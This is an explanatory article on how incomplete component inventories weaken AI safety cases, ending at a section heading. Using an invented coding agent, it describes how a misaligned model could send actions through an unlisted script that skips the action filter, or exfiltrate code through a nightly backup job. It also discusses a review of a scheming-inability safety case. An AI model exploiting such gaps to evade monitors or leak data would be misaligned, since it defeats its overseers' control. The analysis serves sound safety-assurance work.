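# Incomplete System Inventories in AI Safety Cases

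## What a safety case assumes about the system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now write them, or something close to them, when they decide whether to train, use or release a model. Each case describes the system, including an inventory of the parts, connections and outside services that its writers assume the system has. An inventory is incomplete when the running system depends on something missing from it. The safety case then describes a system that differs from the one in use, and the difference may or may not be harmless.

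An inventory of an AI system can easily miss components because they come from so many sources. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical AI system as a combination of frontier models, other machine-learning components, traditional software, hardware and human operators. One company may have trained the model, another may run the servers, and volunteers may maintain much of the code that connects them.

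### Claim, argument and evidence

A common layout divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, for instance that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A broad claim at the top ("the system is safe enough") is usually split into narrower ones, which are split again until evidence can support each one directly.

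The argument connecting claims to evidence is the easiest part of a safety case to skip. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that in one published template for AI, a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between. A reader can see that somebody ran tests, but has to guess why the tests were enough.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list two further elements: the objectives the system must meet and the scope within which the case holds. In their sketch of a case for a chatbot-like system, the objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report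 from outside experts who attempted to make it misbehave.

The system inventory is part of a safety case's scope. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the scope opens with a system specification of five entries. Three concern the model: its size, its initial training and its later tuning with human feedback. Another is that anyone with a free account can use it, and the last is a safeguard, an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. The specification does not list libraries, servers or passwords. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient even for near-term systems. But an agent that runs commands on a company's machines would need a far longer specification, and most of the extra entries would not concern the model.

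The same sketch has an expiry rule. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for additional training using up to a tenth of the original compute. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new case. Because the rule covers only growth in the model's abilities, connecting the same model to a new database would not require a new case unless the connection raised its measured abilities.

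### Who writes it, who reviews it and what it decides

Safety cases inform "go/no go" decisions, such as whether to build, buy, license or deploy a system. In the usual process described by Buhl and colleagues, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the result goes to the decision-makers, who may be a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Everyone involved starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

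This arrangement gives the developer control of the inventory. A reviewer with only the document can check whether the evidence supports the developer's claims about the listed parts. To find out whether the list is right, the reviewer needs some access to the system, or to people who work on it every day and know its obscure parts.

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, as Habli and colleagues recount, and the practice later spread to fields such as defence, aviation, railways and offshore oil. Engineers in these fields could usually assume a stable design because they built to precise specifications, from components whose behaviour they understood well. Lee and colleagues write that once engineers had validated a system against fixed requirements, the safety justification largely held until the next design change or certification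 cycle.

AI developers are less able to specify a system's design and keep it fixed from a given date. They discover many of a model's capabilities after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues note that such updates can arrive without notice, which undermines the assumption that the owner can freeze the configuration after approval. But they also acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with operational drift, human operators and systems that engineers can only partly observe, which limits the contrast.

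A stable design did not guarantee a good safety case either. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review drew attention to how safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

Safety engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system is decommissioned. Feakins and colleagues criticize work on frontier AI for concentrating on the moment of deployment, when the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and calls it safe to release. In aviation, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one step. Starting early also helps with the inventory, because the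 team can record each part when somebody adds it. A team that starts the week before release has to reconstruct the list from memory and from whatever is running by then.

### How AI developers use safety cases at the end of 2026

The three leading American developers have all committed to some form of written safety argument, though they differ on what prompts it and what they call it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the complexity of new AI capabilities makes it hard for them to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

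According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines have someone from another team look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify what the case contains. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. An unlisted component could be such a problem. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them.

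OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on November 18, covers a model's whole life in three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the main measures for the research stage. Models are trained in an environment with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order. Each of these measures presupposes an inventory, because staff have to know what the connections are to cut them all, and a central halt order works only on jobs that are set up to receive it.

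Google ties its safety cases to what a model can do. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. When a model reaches one, Google uses a safety case to help assess the remaining risk. Google DeepMind (February 2025), the company's AI laboratory, had already explained that a corporate governance body must approve the case before general release. Google DeepMind (September 2025) later extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

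The framework does not call for a safety case for models below a critical level. For misuse risks, Google requires an assessment of deployment safeguards only when it releases a model externally. For risks from automated AI research and from models acting against their developers' intentions, it also requires an assessment for high-risk internal deployments. An agent that runs inside the company on a less capable model might therefore never have a safety case, even if it can reach many systems. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the April update but says that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment.

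Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, requires these reports to explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the active safeguards fit together, and to assess the overall level of risk. The policy now bases its industry-wide recommendations on arguments rather than fixed safety levels. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" for safety, for instance that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for sabotage but does not guarantee it, and it does not commit to following all the recommendations unilaterally. It aims to have credible outsiders review its Risk Reports. Since April, it has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the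 company's directors, request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's policy comes close to addressing incomplete inventories when it discusses AI that could automate the work of large research teams. It says developers should be able to argue that such AI would give even malicious insiders little help in causing a catastrophe. The policy notes that this requires accounting for internal tools that are less restricted than the products customers see. These tools are also among the most likely to be left off an inventory, because the people who build them are often their only users.

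### An invented example: a coding agent with twelve components

Suppose a company gives its engineers a coding agent, an AI system that edits the company's software and runs commands on its computers. The safety team writes a safety case whose inventory has 12 entries.

| | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Reads the task and decides on the next step |
| 2 | System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions |
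| 3 | Agent program | Passes the model's decisions to the tools and returns the results |
| 4 | File editor (tool) | Changes files |
| 5 | Command runner (tool) | Executes commands on the computer |
| 6 | Test runner (tool) | Checks whether changed code still works |
| 7 | Version-control client (tool) | Saves changes to the company's shared code |
| 8 | Action filter (safeguard) | Blocks dangerous actions before they happen |
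| 9 | Log reviewer (safeguard) | Reads records of past actions and alerts staff |
| 10 | Package mirror | Holds approved copies of public software for the agent to install |
| 11 | Credential store | Keeps passwords and access keys |
| 12 | Logging service | Records what the agent does |

The team's top claim is that when engineers use the agent on internal code, it will not send that code outside the company or damage the services its customers rely on, even if the model tries to. This makes the argument a control case, a safety case arguing that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the AI model tried to cause it. Three narrower claims support the top claim: the action filter checks every action before it happens, the log reviewer receives a record of everything the agent has done, and the package mirror is the agent's only source of outside software. The team's evidence consists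 of test results for both safeguards and a copy of the network settings.

A *component* is anything that the system's behaviour or safeguards depend on, whether or not it is software. For example, the system prompt is a few paragraphs of English, but it is a component because changing it changes what the agent does. The *inventory* is the table above.

A *dependency* is a component that another component needs in order to work. The test runner depends directly on the package mirror, from which it fetches the software it needs. The mirror uses a key from the credential store to log in to a public software archive, so the test runner also depends indirectly on the credential store. An engineer who looked only at the test runner would not see this indirect dependency.

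The company can generate a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software components in a product and how they depend on one another. The SBOM for the agent program might list a particular version of a library for reading web pages and record that this library depends on another one for decoding text. In practice, an SBOM may be incomplete.

Some components stay off every list because of how people work. *Undocumented tooling* means scripts, plug-ins and tools in use that no official description of the system mentions. For example, an engineer tired of restarting the agent by hand might write a script that does it overnight, and colleagues might copy it. *Shadow infrastructure* means machines, accounts, services or connections in use that the people responsible for security do not know about, such as a rented server where a team once tried out the agent and a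 copy is still running. The two can overlap, as when the restart script runs on that server. A script that the security staff know about but never wrote down is only undocumented.

A safety team could leave the script or the server out of its inventory without bad faith, or even much carelessness. It may have interviewed the right people, tested both safeguards thoroughly, and described all 12 listed components accurately. Even so, its argument may not hold if the system has a thirteenth component.

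## How a missing component breaks the argument

The coding agent's safety team checked parts of the agent and then drew a conclusion about the whole. Safety engineers call this step decomposition, and it works only if the list of parts is complete. A mechanic who has inspected a car's brakes, tyres and steering can call the car roadworthy only by assuming that nothing else could make it unsafe.

### The claim that nothing is missing

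Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, states this assumption in a "sideclaim". Each step of an argument has a parent claim, the subclaims that support it and, usually, a sideclaim giving the conditions under which the step is sound. For a claim split over the components of a system, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, write the sideclaim as the question "are these disjoint and complete?" Parts are disjoint if they do not overlap and complete if none is missing. For the coding agent, completeness would mean that the agent's behaviour and safeguards depend on these 12 components and no others. The team's top claim relies on this assumption, although the team never wrote it down.

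*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses an example to show what happens when a sideclaim fails. An electrician has installed a light and wants to argue that it works. The argument has three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, and a sideclaim that these are the only cases to consider. Then somebody objects that the light must also keep working next month. Nobody has found a fault in any of the three parts, but the sideclaim has lost its support, and so has the claim that the light works.

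In Assurance 2.0, a parent claim counts as true only if its sideclaim and all its subclaims do. Otherwise it is "unsupported", which is different from false. If a coding agent has a thirteenth component that the inventory omits, the agent may still be safe, but the team's safety case no longer gives a good reason to think so.

Bloomfield and Rushby also put numbers on this. They weight the confidence in each part by that part's share of the total concern, add up the results, and multiply the sum by the confidence in the sideclaim:

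confidence in the whole = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) × confidence in the sideclaim

In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another hazard alone and 10% from everything else. An assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system handles them. Weighting these figures by share of risk gives an overall confidence of 90.5%. If the assessor is 99% sure that the split is sound, the overall confidence falls to 89.6%.

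Suppose the coding agent's team is 99% confident in its claims about all 12 listed components taken together, but only 80% confident that the list is complete. Its confidence in the whole safety case is then 79.2%. Flawless evidence about the 12 components would raise that to only 80%, so the team would do better to spend its next week looking for missing components.

These figures are subjective probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some researchers think such numbers convey false precision. The formula is also severe because it leaves out the possibility that the system is safe even though the list is incomplete.

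### Recording doubts about the list

A team can rarely prove that its inventory is complete, so it needs a way to record how far it trusts the list. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues use the term *assurance deficit* for any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a claim. They compare these gaps to blind spots, where nobody has looked and there might be evidence for or against the claim. They recommend discussing the gaps in a separate "confidence argument", which explains why anyone should believe the safety argument.

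The worked example is an insulin pump. The safety argument covers hazards to the patient, such as a wrong dose, an electric shock or an infection. The confidence argument examines the safety argument's assumptions, including that the list of hazards is complete and that the design document describes the pump accurately. The document might not match the pump because a word processor corrupted it, somebody cited the wrong version, or a patient altered the pump. The last case closely resembles a missing component, because a document that was correct when engineers wrote it no longer describes the pump in use.

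Hawkins and colleagues accept that no team can close every gap. They consider a gap tolerable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or if the rest of the argument barely depends on the point. They offer both reasons for the altered pump, since there are no reports of patients tampering with it and its internal checks would probably reveal tampering. A lack of reports is less reassuring for an AI inventory. There may be no unlisted tools, or the people who would report them may not know about them.

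A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. For example, "A copy of the agent is running on a rented server" is a defeater, while "We have not searched for other copies of the agent" describes an assurance deficit.

Assurance 2.0 lets a reviewer attach a defeater to any point in an argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates, the challenged claim counts as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it. If the investigation confirms the defeater rather than refuting it, the team must change the case, and perhaps the system, or accept the problem as a residual risk.

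If reviewers applied this rule strictly, no safety case could be finished, because a reviewer can always suspect a missing component. The solution is to accept a residual risk, but Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification that considers both the likelihood of the problem and its impact.

Teams also need encouragement to question their own work. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice and proposes a process in which writers look for ways the system may not be safe. For an inventory, that means suspecting that something is missing and asking how much the omission would weaken each claim.

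### Which claims depend on the inventory

How much damage a missing component does depends on what a claim covers. "The action filter recognized 99% of the dangerous commands in our test" is about one component, so an unlisted server elsewhere in the company does not affect it. Other claims implicitly refer to the whole inventory, often with words such as "every", "only", "no", "separate" or "same". The coding agent's safety case relies on four kinds of these claims.

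| Kind of claim | Example from the coding agent | What the inventory must show |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The action filter checks every action | Every route that an action can take |
| Independence | If the filter misses something, the log reviewer will catch it | Everything that both safeguards need in order to work |
| Sameness | The test results apply to the agent that engineers use | Everything that could differ between the two |
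| Absence | The agent has no other source of outside software | Every connection, direct or indirect |

### Coverage: every action is checked

Suppose the filter misses 1% of dangerous actions in tests. Suppose also that the engineer's overnight restart script launches the agent in an old way that skips the filter. Let *u* be the share of dangerous actions that take this unlisted route, and *q* the share of the remaining ones that the filter misses. Then:

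share missed = (1 − u)q + u

If *u* is 5%, then 500 out of every 10,000 dangerous actions go through the script unchecked. The filter checks the other 9,500 and misses 95. In total, 595 get through, or 5.95%, which is about six times the rate in the safety case.

A better filter barely helps. Cutting its error rate to a tenth brings the total down to 5.1%, and a perfect filter would still leave 5%. Keeping the original filter but halving the share that goes through the script brings the total down to about 3.5%.

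Tests of the filter cannot reveal the problem. Testers give the filter a set of actions and count how many it misses, which measures *q*. This does not measure *u*, because the count excludes actions that never reach the filter.

The team also can't estimate *u* from ordinary traffic. The coding agent's case is a control case, so it has to hold even if the model is trying to cause harm. A model that discovered the script could send all its harmful actions through it. *u* would then be close to 100%, even if only one in 20 ordinary actions went through the script.

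### Independence: one safeguard backs up another

The coding agent has two safeguards, an action filter and a log reviewer, and its team hopes that the reviewer will catch what the filter misses. If each misses 1% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1% of 1%, or one dangerous action in 10,000.

Now suppose that both safeguards load their rules from a small settings server that nobody listed. The server is down 0.5% of the time, and neither safeguard catches anything without it. If *s* is the share of time the server is down, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the safeguards' own failure rates, then:

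share missed by both = s + (1 − s) × p₁ × p₂

The result is about 0.51%, roughly 50 times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of it comes from the settings server, so improving either safeguard would make little difference. If the two 1% figures already included the server's failures, the combined figure would still be just over 0.50%. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the link, because each would still have a 1% failure rate.

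The effect of an outage also depends on how the safeguard fails. The calculation above assumes that the action filter lets everything through when it cannot load its rules. If the filter blocks everything instead, an outage stops the agent's work and no dangerous action gets through.

The same mistake can occur in the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a program for which testing gives 95% confidence that a certain fault is absent, and automated code analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent and diverse enough, it drops to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because, here too, the calculation assigns no confidence to the case in which the sideclaim fails.

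A large outage at Facebook (now Meta) shows how a shared dependency can disable a service and the means of repairing it at the same time. According to Facebook (2021), a command issued during routine maintenance on October 4, 2021 was supposed to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network linking its data centres, but it disconnected the entire backbone. The company had an audit tool to stop such mistakes, but a bug kept it from blocking the command.

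The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses. Engineers had designed these servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, since that normally meant a fault in their own connection. When the backbone went down, the servers withdrew, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

Many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate needed DNS, so they broke as well. The engineers could not get into the data centres over the normal network. Their out-of-band access, a separate path meant for emergencies, was down too. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them further. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and lasted until the evening, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*

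Facebook's engineers obviously knew they had a backbone and DNS servers, so an inventory that named both would have helped only if it also showed that the repair tools needed DNS and that DNS needed the backbone. Facebook does not say whether anyone had recorded those dependencies. The company ran "storm" drills, in which it shut down a service, a data centre or a whole region, and it credits them with helping it restart safely. But a drill can reveal dependencies only on the things it switches off, and no drill had simulated the loss of the global backbone.

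### Sameness: what the team tested is what runs

Hawkins and colleagues mention that test evidence can mislead when testers accidentally test a different version of the system. With an AI service, the same model can behave differently depending on the computers and software that run it.

One example is from August and September 2025, when some users of Anthropic's Claude models began getting worse answers. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic ran Claude on three types of hardware, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aimed to give users the same quality on each. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying it has "strict equivalence standards" for the different versions.

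One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. After that happened, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

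The effect also depended on where customers bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A safety case that listed "Claude Sonnet 4" as one component would have hidden all these differences.

Another bug, introduced on August 25, came from misconfigured servers and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for an occasional error in how Claude picked its next word. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which could make the system discard the most likely next word. The service had come to depend on code whose full effect nobody knew, so even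 a careful inventory would probably have described it wrongly.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems. The company was still identifying affected models when it had nearly finished the repairs. On September 12, it added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing that it had identified the root causes. It later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, thought the more basic problem was an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code.

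The effect on a safety case is easy to calculate. If *v* is the share of requests that run on an untested configuration, *f* the failure rate on the tested one and *g* the unknown failure rate on the other, then:

overall failure rate = (1 − v)f + vg

If *f* is 1% and *v* is 16%, as in the worst hour of the misrouting, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.84% to 16.84%. The upper end is extreme because it applies only if the untested configuration always fails. McAllister reports lower quality and does not report any loss of safety. But evaluations that missed the bugs are weak evidence that safety was unaffected.

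Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company blamed three changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter, and introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Customers who used the models through Anthropic's API noticed no change.

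The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' daily use. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The new line in the system prompt had gone through several weeks of testing without trouble, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

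The same problem could arise with the invented coding agent. Its inventory includes a system prompt and an agent program, but not which version of either the team tested. An engineer could change a line of the prompt, and all 12 entries would still be correct.

### Absence: there is no route out

A missing component only partly weakens a claim about coverage, since a filter that sees 95% of actions is still useful. But it can make a claim that something does not exist false. If the team says the agent has no route out of the company, one unlisted outside connection disproves this, however little traffic it carries and however many other connections the team has checked.

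The unlisted connection does not have to involve the agent directly. Suppose a scheduled job copies the company's shared code to an outside backup service every night. The agent can write to the shared code, so it can put information in a file and wait for the job to send it outside the company. The team's copy of the network settings might correctly show that the agent's machine has no connection to the backup service. People at the company may never have thought of the backup as a route out, because they see it as a safety measure.

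A team usually supports a claim of absence, such as "there is no route out", by listing the possible routes and ruling them out one at a time. This resembles what Bloomfield and colleagues call eliminative argumentation, in which the writer starts with the opposite claim, "there is a route out", and tries to refute every reason why it might be true. The writer has to refute them all because one good reason would establish that opposite claim.

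But the list of reasons must itself be complete. An open connection on the package mirror would mean that there is a route out, but it does not follow that closing the connection leaves none. Inferring this would be denying the antecedent, a fallacy that Bloomfield and colleagues warn of when they turn a positive argument into a negative one. The inference becomes valid if "if" can be strengthened to "if and only if". For the coding agent, this means showing that every possible route out is on the list, which is another completeness claim.

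The size of the system also matters, because a team can be almost certain about each machine and still have good reason to doubt a claim about the whole network. Suppose a network has 200 machines and the team is 99.9% sure, for each one, that it has no unlisted connection to the internet. If those judgments are independent, the chance that no machine has one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. For 1,000 machines, it is about 37%.

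An unlisted connection may refute the claim without doing any harm. For example, the backup service may encrypt everything it receives and never show it to anyone. The team might then be able to defend a narrower claim, but it would need new evidence about the service.

### Could an external guard replace the inventory?

A sceptic might say that listing a system's components is unnecessary if a good enough guard checks everything the AI model outputs. On this view, a sensible engineer would treat the model as a black box, since nobody fully understands how large models work.

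Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) support the architecture behind this objection. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while they run. They consider attempts to make the models themselves trustworthy "intrinsically difficult" and expect them to provide little credible assurance. But they also say that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how the system works and how it fails. They do not conclude that engineers can do without an inventory.

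Filtering everything that leaves a system can considerably shorten the inventory. Suppose the company runs the coding agent inside a sealed environment with a single exit, and the action filter inspects everything that passes through it. An engineer who adds an unlisted script inside the environment does not create a new way around the filter, so the team can worry less about leaving out scripts, libraries and plug-ins inside it.

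However, the argument now depends on there being only one exit, and showing that there are no others requires an inventory of connections. If the restart script launches a second copy of the agent on the rented server, that copy's actions bypass the guard.

The guard is also software with its own dependencies. It needs a computer to run on, a set of rules, and permission to block actions. It may also need a model, since Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some outputs are hard to check without AI. They want such a guard to be diverse from the system it watches. If both call the same model through the same outside provider, one faulty update could affect both.

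Facebook's audit tool was a guard of this sort, and one bug defeated it. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by Communications of the ACM, was alarmed that the tool could be a single point of failure. Another, Fred Cohen, said that all tools have bugs, "thus the need for redundancy and fail-safes".

Finally, a guard's rules have to account for what is outside the box. The coding agent's filter might allow it to delete an old file that no listed program uses. If an unlisted billing program reads that file every night, the deletion could stop the company from charging its customers. The filter would have inspected the deletion and applied its rules correctly, but whoever wrote those rules did not know about the billing program.

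## Deciding what belongs to the system

A claim that the coding agent will not disrupt customers' services depends on the billing program, even though that program is not part of the agent. So a team has to decide how far the system extends before it lists any components. The *system boundary* separates what a safety case is meant to show is safe from what counts as surroundings. A team can draw it around the model alone, around the model with its prompts, tools and memory, or around the whole organisation that runs them.

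The system boundary determines what counts as a complete inventory. For the coding agent, a list with one entry is complete if the safety case covers only the model, but the same list lacks 11 components if the case covers the whole agent. Automated listing can find many of the components, but people have to decide which ones the case should cover.

### Three possible boundaries

A safety case that covers only the model is the easiest to keep accurate, because the developer can name one exact version, test it repeatedly and reuse the results for every product built on it. This kind of case suits claims about ability. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, whatever prompts and tools they give it, the safety case doesn't need to list the products that use it. But testers have to try good prompts and tools before they can make that claim. The case also leaves out the safeguards, permissions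 and connections that determine what the model can do in a particular workplace.

A boundary around the configured agent includes these. A control case needs at least this wide a boundary, because most of its safeguards are outside the model. But the system then changes whenever somebody edits a prompt or adds a tool, so its description goes out of date sooner. This boundary also omits the people who give the agent its work, approve its changes and can switch it off.

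Including the organisation in the system covers those people and the procedures they follow. However, an organisation has no obvious boundary. It has suppliers, contractors and customers, and a team that tried to list everything these depend on would never finish.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., April 2026) shows what can happen when a safety case does not settle what belongs to the system. The paper examines a 2025 case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and Gemini 2.5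 Pro did too poorly on tests to have both.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts, so they wouldn't all follow the first opinion they heard. They then used Assurance 2.0 to check its scope and logic, drew their own model of the system, worked out four routes to serious harm and weighed the test results. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, they worked as if trying to show that the system was unsafe.

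Google DeepMind had little part in the review. Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the safety case, clarified what the top-level claim meant before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers report no other contact, so internal documents they did not see may have answered some of their questions.

The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included the agent program, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The case did not specify how much the model could do without approval, which internal systems it could reach, how many copies would run or what would happen when a new version replaced it.

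The surroundings were just as unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers found no account of which teams would use the model, for what purpose, or who would oversee them. They also found no stated assumption about whether the company's systems were isolated from the rest of the world.

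The missing description of oversight weakens the argument. A scheming model needs exceptional stealth only if somebody is watching it closely. Google DeepMind assumed that people would oversee the model about as well as they oversee human employees. The argument therefore depends on the model's abilities and also on human reviewers, monitoring software and approval rules that the case does not describe.

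To continue their work, the reviewers had to draw a system model of their own. It has 11 components in four layers:

- **People:** whoever assigns the task, and whoever reviews the work and can intervene.
- **Orchestration:** the agent program, the software that assembles prompts and background information, and the memory.
- **Inference:** the language model.
- **Control and execution:** access rules, the gateway to tools, safety monitors, logs and the procedure for handling incidents.

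The reviewers' claim that Google DeepMind's tests examined only the language model is a little harsh, because in the awareness tests the model ran as an agent on a Linux computer and could read its own code. But this was a test setup, and most tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what the model might learn from weeks of stored memories in a real workplace.

A system can be more capable of scheming than the model inside it, because the other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. If the coding agent's system prompt mentions that staff read the logs every Monday, it gives the model important information about its oversight that the model would otherwise have to discover. An agent program can also link many small, harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence, even if the model is bad at hiding a single large harmful step.

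The reviewers reached this conclusion through analysis and did not demonstrate it with Gemini, but it affected how they judged the tests. They found moderate support for the claim that the model rarely showed the behaviours tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the 11 awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

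The reviewers also gave reasons to include the organisation, all of them risks that a description of a single agent would miss. A company may run many copies of an agent that each have limited access but can together reach almost the whole network. A later version of the model may differ from the one that passed the tests. Managers may relax oversight to save money, or the staff in charge of safety may lack the necessary skills.

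One of their historical examples supports this well. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Nobody had to hide anything, because the update travelled by a privileged route and ordinary checks failed to stop it. A faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 is a less convincing example, because the firm lost more than $460 million, under half the $1 billion the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

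Google DeepMind could object that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a release decision. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they chose the stricter standard. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field. A paper that explores a method can leave the deployment unspecified, but a document used to approve a particular deployment has to specify it.

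### What a reviewer should ask to see

The reviewers recommended that developers supply a model of the system and another of its surroundings. The table sorts their more detailed requests by where the system's boundary is drawn. Each row adds to the one above, because a safety case about an agent also needs the information about its underlying AI model.

| What the case covers | What to ask for |
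|---|---|
| Model alone | The exact version; the prompts, tools and monitors in the tests; reasons to think the results apply to real use |
| Model with prompts, tools and memory | A diagram of the parts and their connections; permissions and network access; sample logs; evidence that the safeguards ran in the setting the case describes |
| Whole organisation | The teams and tasks involved; who can block the system or shut it down; how staff control changes; any assumed isolation from other systems |

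For every boundary, a reviewer should also ask how long the case is valid and what would invalidate it sooner. Google DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" of the model within four months but gave no measurable condition for withdrawing the case. Meanwhile, the reviewers pointed out that developers are working to improve planning and situational awareness because these abilities make their products more useful.

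Some of this information is sensitive. For example, a diagram of a company's internal network would help an attacker. In such cases, the reviewers want the developer to acknowledge that the document exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

### RobotCorp: a customer draws its own boundary

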